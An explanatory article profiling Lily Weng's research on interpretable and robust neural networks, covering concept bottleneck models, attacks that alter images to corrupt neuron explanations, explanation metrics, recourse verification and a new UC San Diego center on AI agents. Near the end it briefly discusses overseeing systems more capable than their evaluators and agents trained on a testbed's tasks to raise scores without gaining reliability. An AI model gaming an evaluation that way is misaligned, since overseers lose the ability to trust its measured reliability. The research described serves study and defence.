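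The limit does make explanations more complete. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each bird species, the Label-free model changed 49 percent of its predictions, so a list of its top five reasons would have left out a lot. VLG-CBM changed 0.12 percent, as expected of a model trained to use about five weights per species.

Automatic labels can also be wrong. Li and Huai (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* that methods relying on language models for concept labels ignore how uncertain those labels are. Their method estimates this uncertainty and accounts for it in training.

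### Concept bottlenecks in language models

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues applied the idea to text in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024, presented in 2025). To sort restaurant reviews into positive and negative, they had ChatGPT list concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews. A second model scored how closely each review matched each concept. On four datasets, the finished models' accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of that of ordinary models, and on two it was slightly higher.

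Sun and colleagues reached that result with a correction that sets a concept's training score to zero whenever the text belongs to another class. This raised accuracy by 1 to 5 points, but it may also bring leakage back. A positive review that complains about the price gets a zero for "overpriced", so the neuron for that concept learns partly about price and partly about whether the review is negative. They did find that the neuron was related to price. When they switched it off, the predictions for 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive, and a separate model judged that 79 percent of those reviews called the place overpriced.

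Generating text is harder, because no list of concepts covers everything needed to choose the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore added unnamed neurons to a version of the language model Llama 3. The model could then rely on these instead of the named ones. To prevent this, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the concept from the unnamed neurons, while training those neurons to make it fail.

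They tested the result by turning up one named neuron, such as "sport", and checking whether the model wrote about sport. On news topics, this worked 85 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent without the extra training. On an encyclopedia dataset, the extra training raised the rate from 21 to 76 percent. The text became somewhat less natural on most of the datasets, as measured by another language model. The explanations are also coarse, because the news model had only four named concepts and everything else went through unnamed neurons.

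### Testing the explanations themselves

The lab has also questioned how far to trust neuron explanations. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) applied a question from Weng's MIT work, how much small changes to an input matter, to these explanations. They slightly altered the images that Network Dissection and MILAN use to explain a network, without changing the network itself.

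They first added random noise too faint to see, with a standard deviation of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a late layer of a scene-recognition network, this changed 29 percent of MILAN's explanations and 6 percent of Network Dissection's. MILAN writes free text, so they counted a change only when a score for similarity in meaning fell below a cutoff they had set by reading 500 pairs of explanations.

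Deliberate changes had a much larger effect. Altering fewer than 10 percent of the images, by at most 4/255 per pixel, changed Network Dissection's explanation for about 96 percent of the tested neurons in that layer. One neuron's explanation went from "bus" to "bed". This matters if, for example, an auditor looking for neurons that respond to skin color has to use images from the company under audit. The study did not cover CLIP-Dissect, which also depends on a set of images.

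Another problem is how to tell whether an explanation is right. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 measures that researchers use or could use for this. In the paper's example, a neuron that activates for pets is active on the first three of six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
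|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron activates on all images of pets and no others, "pet" and "animal" both get perfect recall, which is the share of activating images that fit the explanation. "Pet" and "dog" both get perfect precision, which is the share of fitting images that activate the neuron. Intersection over union divides the number of images that do both by the number that do either, so only "pet" gets a perfect score.

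They turned this into two sanity checks. The first randomly removes half the labels from a correct concept, which makes it too narrow. The second adds random labels until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. A good measure's score should fall both times. They tried the measures on real neurons from image and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A measure passed if its score fell for more than 90 percent of neurons in every test.

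Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1-score, intersection over union and AUPRC, which summarizes precision and recall over all cutoffs. Most of the others failed because concepts are rare. If 10 images in 10,000 show a heron, doubling the heron labels to 20 adds 10 mistakes. Accuracy falls only from 100 to 99.9 percent, while intersection over union falls from 1 to 0.5.

Correlation also did best at identifying the right explanation for neurons with a known role. But it failed the check for broad concepts when half the sample came from the neuron's strongest activations, a shortcut that two well-known 2023 studies of language models had used.

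These results also weaken some of the lab's own evidence. In a common test, people see the inputs that activate a neuron most and judge whether the explanation fits them. This in effect measures recall, so it can detect an explanation that is too narrow but not one that is too broad. The lab had used versions of this test for CLIP-Dissect and the Label-free model, and it used one again for the text classifiers of Sun and colleagues, whose neurons got an average rating of 4.12 out of 5.

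In the lab's latest work, *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) give mathematical guarantees for explanations of neurons. They treat explaining a neuron as the reverse of ordinary machine learning, because they start with a function and look for the concept it matches, rather than starting with a concept, such as labeled pictures of cats, and looking for a function. This let them adapt existing theory to limit how far a match measured on a sample of images can differ from the match on images in general. They also repeat the search on many random resamples of the images and report a set of possible concepts, with a guaranteed probability that the set contains the right one.

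Such a guarantee is less useful for a neuron that doesn't represent a clear concept. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), by another group, criticizes current methods for assuming that every neuron picks out a distinctive feature and that every proposed concept is accurate. Its method first sets aside neurons that do not distinguish much, then tests each explanation of the remaining neurons against the neuron it describes.

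## What does she say the research is for, and who has supported it?

Weng publicly justifies her research by arguing that people need to know how neural networks reach their answers and how easily they fail, because the networks are now used in decisions where a mistake can do serious harm. In her 2024 summary, written for a talk to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), she says adversarial examples have raised serious concerns because neural networks are now used in self-driving cars, aircraft control and malware detection.

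She named more areas in two statements about awards, one from 2024 in UC San Diego Today's *UC San Diego Assistant Professor Recognized with Intel Rising Star Faculty Award* and the other in an April 2025 UC San Diego article about a federal grant. In both, she says that healthcare, transportation and criminal justice urgently need transparent and reliable AI. She says more interpretable diagnostic tools would help doctors make informed decisions and benefit their patients, and more robust and interpretable driving systems would cause fewer accidents. She gives no example for criminal justice.

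The two statements are nearly identical, but the later one leaves out fairness. In 2024 she called for "transparent, equitable and reliable AI systems" and said that her lab's efforts to find and reduce bias would help people regardless of race, gender or socioeconomic status. The 2025 statement omits the word "equitable" and the sentence about bias. Neither article explains the change, which may only reflect the grant's focus on interpretability and robustness.

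Safety has meanwhile become more prominent in the titles of her talks. In July 2025 she spoke at Stanford about interpretability, according to ISL Colloquium's *Toward Trustworthy AI* (2025). In December she returned to her old university for a talk whose title also mentioned adversarial robustness and AI safety, according to National Taiwan University's *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025). She used almost the same title in March 2026 for Illinois Tech's *ECE Seminar Series*. In both abstracts she objects that powerful models "often operate as black boxes". She also gave the overview at an EnCORE workshop on interpretability in February 2026 and helped organize *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), an April workshop.

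In the 2025 article, she says she wants AI systems to be "transparent, controllable and aligned with human values". Her 2024 summary and the two award statements do not mention catastrophic risk, regulation or slowing AI development.

### Diagnosis

Explanations from a concept bottleneck model could help a doctor check a diagnosis. If such a model diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray mainly because it gives the concept "fluid in the lung" a high score, the doctor can look for the fluid. If there is none, she can set that score to zero and see whether the diagnosis changes. Oikarinen and colleagues corrected a model's misclassification of a strainer in this way, but they worked with ordinary photographs. The lab's main interpretability papers tested models on standard collections of images and text. Finding out whether such explanations improve doctors' decisions would take a trial with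 doctors.

In her summary, Weng also mentions work on conformal prediction, which could help a doctor in another way. A conformal method gives a set of possible answers, such as "pneumonia or bronchitis", and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. For a 90 percent guarantee, it runs the model on cases with known answers and finds a score cutoff that the right answer exceeds about 90 percent of the time. For a new case, it returns every answer that scores above the cutoff. The guarantee assumes new cases resemble the old ones, so an adversary who alters the inputs can break it.

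An earlier method, RSCP, was meant to preserve the guarantee even under attack. According to an abstract in National Science Foundation (NSF) records, its guarantee was flawed in practice, and it tended to return very large sets. The researchers repaired the guarantee and then made the sets smaller, by a factor of up to 16.9 on ImageNet. The uncorrected sets could include all 1,000 of ImageNet's labels. Dividing that by 16.9 leaves about 59, which is a big improvement, but a list that long would still be of little use to a doctor making a diagnosis.

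### Driving

The robustness certificates from Weng's MIT work cover changes below a fixed size in each pixel. Rain or glare can change many pixels by a large amount, so these certificates provide little assurance about a camera in bad weather. Weng's summary lists later work on "semantic perturbations", such as rotating a picture or altering its brightness, which are closer to real driving conditions.

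Besides measuring how robust networks are, she has worked on making them more robust. One way is to calculate a certificate during training and adjust the weights to enlarge it, but repeating that calculation is slow. Her summary describes SingleProp, a 2021 method that approximates the calculation and trains up to 13.5 times faster than earlier certificate-based methods.

Driving also involves a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. The NSF's records include a method called RADIAL-RL, which trains agents to withstand small changes to what they observe. The researchers tested it on Atari games, simulated robots and computer-generated game levels. Agents trained this way consistently did better under attack than agents trained by earlier methods.

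The same work introduced Greedy Worst-Case Reward, a measure that estimates how badly an agent could do under attack. If an adversary can push an agent into either of two actions at each of 20 steps, there are more than a million possible sequences, too many to try for every situation. The measure instead follows the action that looks worst at each step. The researchers found it a good estimate of the reward under the worst attack, though none of these tests involved a car on a road. The measure can still miss a sequence that starts with a harmless-looking action and ends badly, so, like CLEVER, it gives an estimate rather than a proof.

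### Loans that an applicant can never get

Weng's clearest work on automated decisions about people concerns loans and jobs. In February 2024 she and Berk Ustun, a colleague at her institute, received $1.2 million from the NSF for the project "Foundations of Recourse Verification in Machine Learning", according to the Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute's *Lily Weng and Berk Ustun Receive $1.2M Grant to Advance Safety* (2024). Recourse here means that a person who gets a bad decision can do something to change it.

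In an invented example, a lender's model gives an applicant one point for a savings account and one for a steady job, and subtracts three for a past default. It approves anyone whose total is at least one. Applicants can open an account or find a job, but they cannot undo a default.

| What the applicant has | Score without a past default | Score with a past default |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −3 |
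| Savings account | 1 | −2 |
| Steady job | 1 | −2 |
| Both | 2 | −1 |

An applicant with neither is denied in both columns. If they have no past default, opening a savings account is enough to get the loan. If they have defaulted before, every row ends in denial, so nothing they do will change the model's prediction.

*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024), which Weng and Ustun co-wrote, introduced a procedure for finding such cases. It works out the reachable set, which is every combination of features a person could reach through their own actions, and checks the model's prediction for each. If all the predictions are denials, the person has no recourse. When each feature has a limited number of possible values, the procedure can find the complete set, and the result is then a proof. The procedure needs only the model's predictions, so an auditor could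 use it on a model whose inner workings the lender keeps secret.

Mathematically, this is close to a robustness certificate, since both prove that no change within some region can alter the model's answer. That is useful when the model has recognized a cat in a photograph, but bad for someone who has been refused a loan. A certificate for an image covers every small change to the pixels, while a reachable set contains only the changes a person can make, some of which may be large.

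On consumer finance data, Kothari and colleagues found that models can shut people out in this way without anyone intending it. With the grant, Weng and Ustun want to build tools that also change a model so that everyone has recourse, and the institute expects the results to inform consumer protection rules. Recourse would not guarantee fairness, because a model could leave every applicant a way to get a loan and still require far more of one group than of another. The test also does not show how long the necessary changes would take or what they would cost.

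### Honors and grants

| Date | Honor or grant | Given by | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | New Faculty Highlights | AAAI | A talk by a new faculty member about their research |
| February 2024 | $1.2 million grant, with Berk Ustun | NSF | Recourse verification |
| July 2024 | Hellman Fellowship for 2024–25 | Hellman Fellows Program at UC San Diego | Research by junior faculty |
| 2024 | Rising Star Faculty Award | Intel | Early-career research that could change the technology industry |
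| April 2025 | Core Program award | NSF | Interpretable networks with robustness guarantees |

The dates for the fellowship and the two grants are those of the university's announcements.

The Intel award is probably the most selective of these. Weng was one of eight winners, with the others from universities including Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Tel Aviv. She described the group as the top eight faculty among 30 leading universities. Intel praised her for laying theoretical and algorithmic foundations for robust machine learning. It also considered innovative teaching and efforts to bring more women and underrepresented minorities into science and engineering, so the award was not based on research alone.

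The Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute announced her Hellman Fellowship. The program began in 1995 at UC Berkeley and UC San Diego and now covers all ten University of California campuses, according to UC Irvine (2024). UC Irvine alone named ten fellows for the same year, so the fellowship is less exclusive than the Intel award.

Weng is the only principal investigator on the 2025 NSF grant. The project would build a system that automatically explains a model's decisions in everyday concepts, and networks that are interpretable from the start. CLIP-Dissect and the lab's concept bottleneck models already do part of this. Robustness guarantees would address the fragility that Srivastava and colleagues found in neuron explanations in 2023. The grant is also meant to make debugging easier and to support students who want to work on AI safety.

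The NSF lists the work on conformal prediction and RADIAL-RL under an earlier award, number 2107189. It also lists three other papers there, on subjects that Weng, in her summary, describes as her lab's. One shows that phrasing a prompt more naturally makes a language model better at explaining neurons and reduces the computation needed. The other two connect neural networks to kernel machines, an older type of model that mathematicians understand better. One of these uses the connection to derive a limit on a network's errors on new data.

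A short biography of the UC San Diego professor on a Stanford website also lists awards from Nvidia and the Army Research Laboratory (ARL), without giving their dates or purposes. Her UC San Diego profile listed her as an assistant professor in 2026. That July, she was on the program for a panel about what the United States should invest in to lead in AI, according to the Council on Competitiveness' *Competitiveness Conversations Across America* (2026). The organizers chose that question, so it doesn't indicate her own views.

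Awards and grants show that other researchers and funders value Weng's work or expect more from it. Grant reviewers judge a proposal before anyone has done the research, so their approval is not evidence that a method works.

### The Center for Principled Agentic Intelligence

Weng's newest role is at a center that UC San Diego launched on October 28, 2026 to study AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of actions toward a goal. Fox reports in *UC San Diego Launches Center for Principled Agentic Intelligence* that the center starts with $1 million over three years and $250,000 in shared computing resources. This is a modest sum for a center with two research initiatives, about as much as Weng and Ustun received for one project. The center's partners include the School of Arts and Humanities and Weng's own Halıcıoğlu School of Data Science and Computing.

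Mikhail Belkin, of Weng's institute, and the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen lead the initiative on AI alignment and society. Alignment here means a system behaves as its developers and users intend. They plan to study how to check for alignment when the system may be more capable than the people evaluating it. For example, a reviewer who cannot follow a long computer program may approve it because it looks right. They also want to find out which training practices are riskiest and how people can keep meaningful oversight of more capable systems.

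Weng leads the initiative on evaluating agents together with Tauhidur Rahman and Haojian Jin, also of her institute, and Rose Yu of the computer science and engineering department. At the launch, they planned to develop ways for outsiders to test how reliable agents are, including an open-source testbed for other researchers.

Agents need their own tests because small error rates compound over a long task. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, its errors are independent, and any one of them ruins the task. It will finish a 10-step task about 90 percent of the time, but a 100-step task only about 37 percent of the time. Real agents can sometimes correct their mistakes, which is another reason to test whole tasks. An open testbed would let others check the results, but developers could also train their agents on its tasks, which might raise the agents' scores more than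 their reliability.

Some of Weng's earlier methods may be hard to use in this work. CLEVER requires a network's gradients and CLIP-Dissect requires its neurons' activations, and an outside evaluator usually cannot get either from a company's private model. The recourse test requires only a model's predictions, so its general approach may be easier to apply. But it depends on listing everything a person could change, and nobody can list every situation an agent might encounter.
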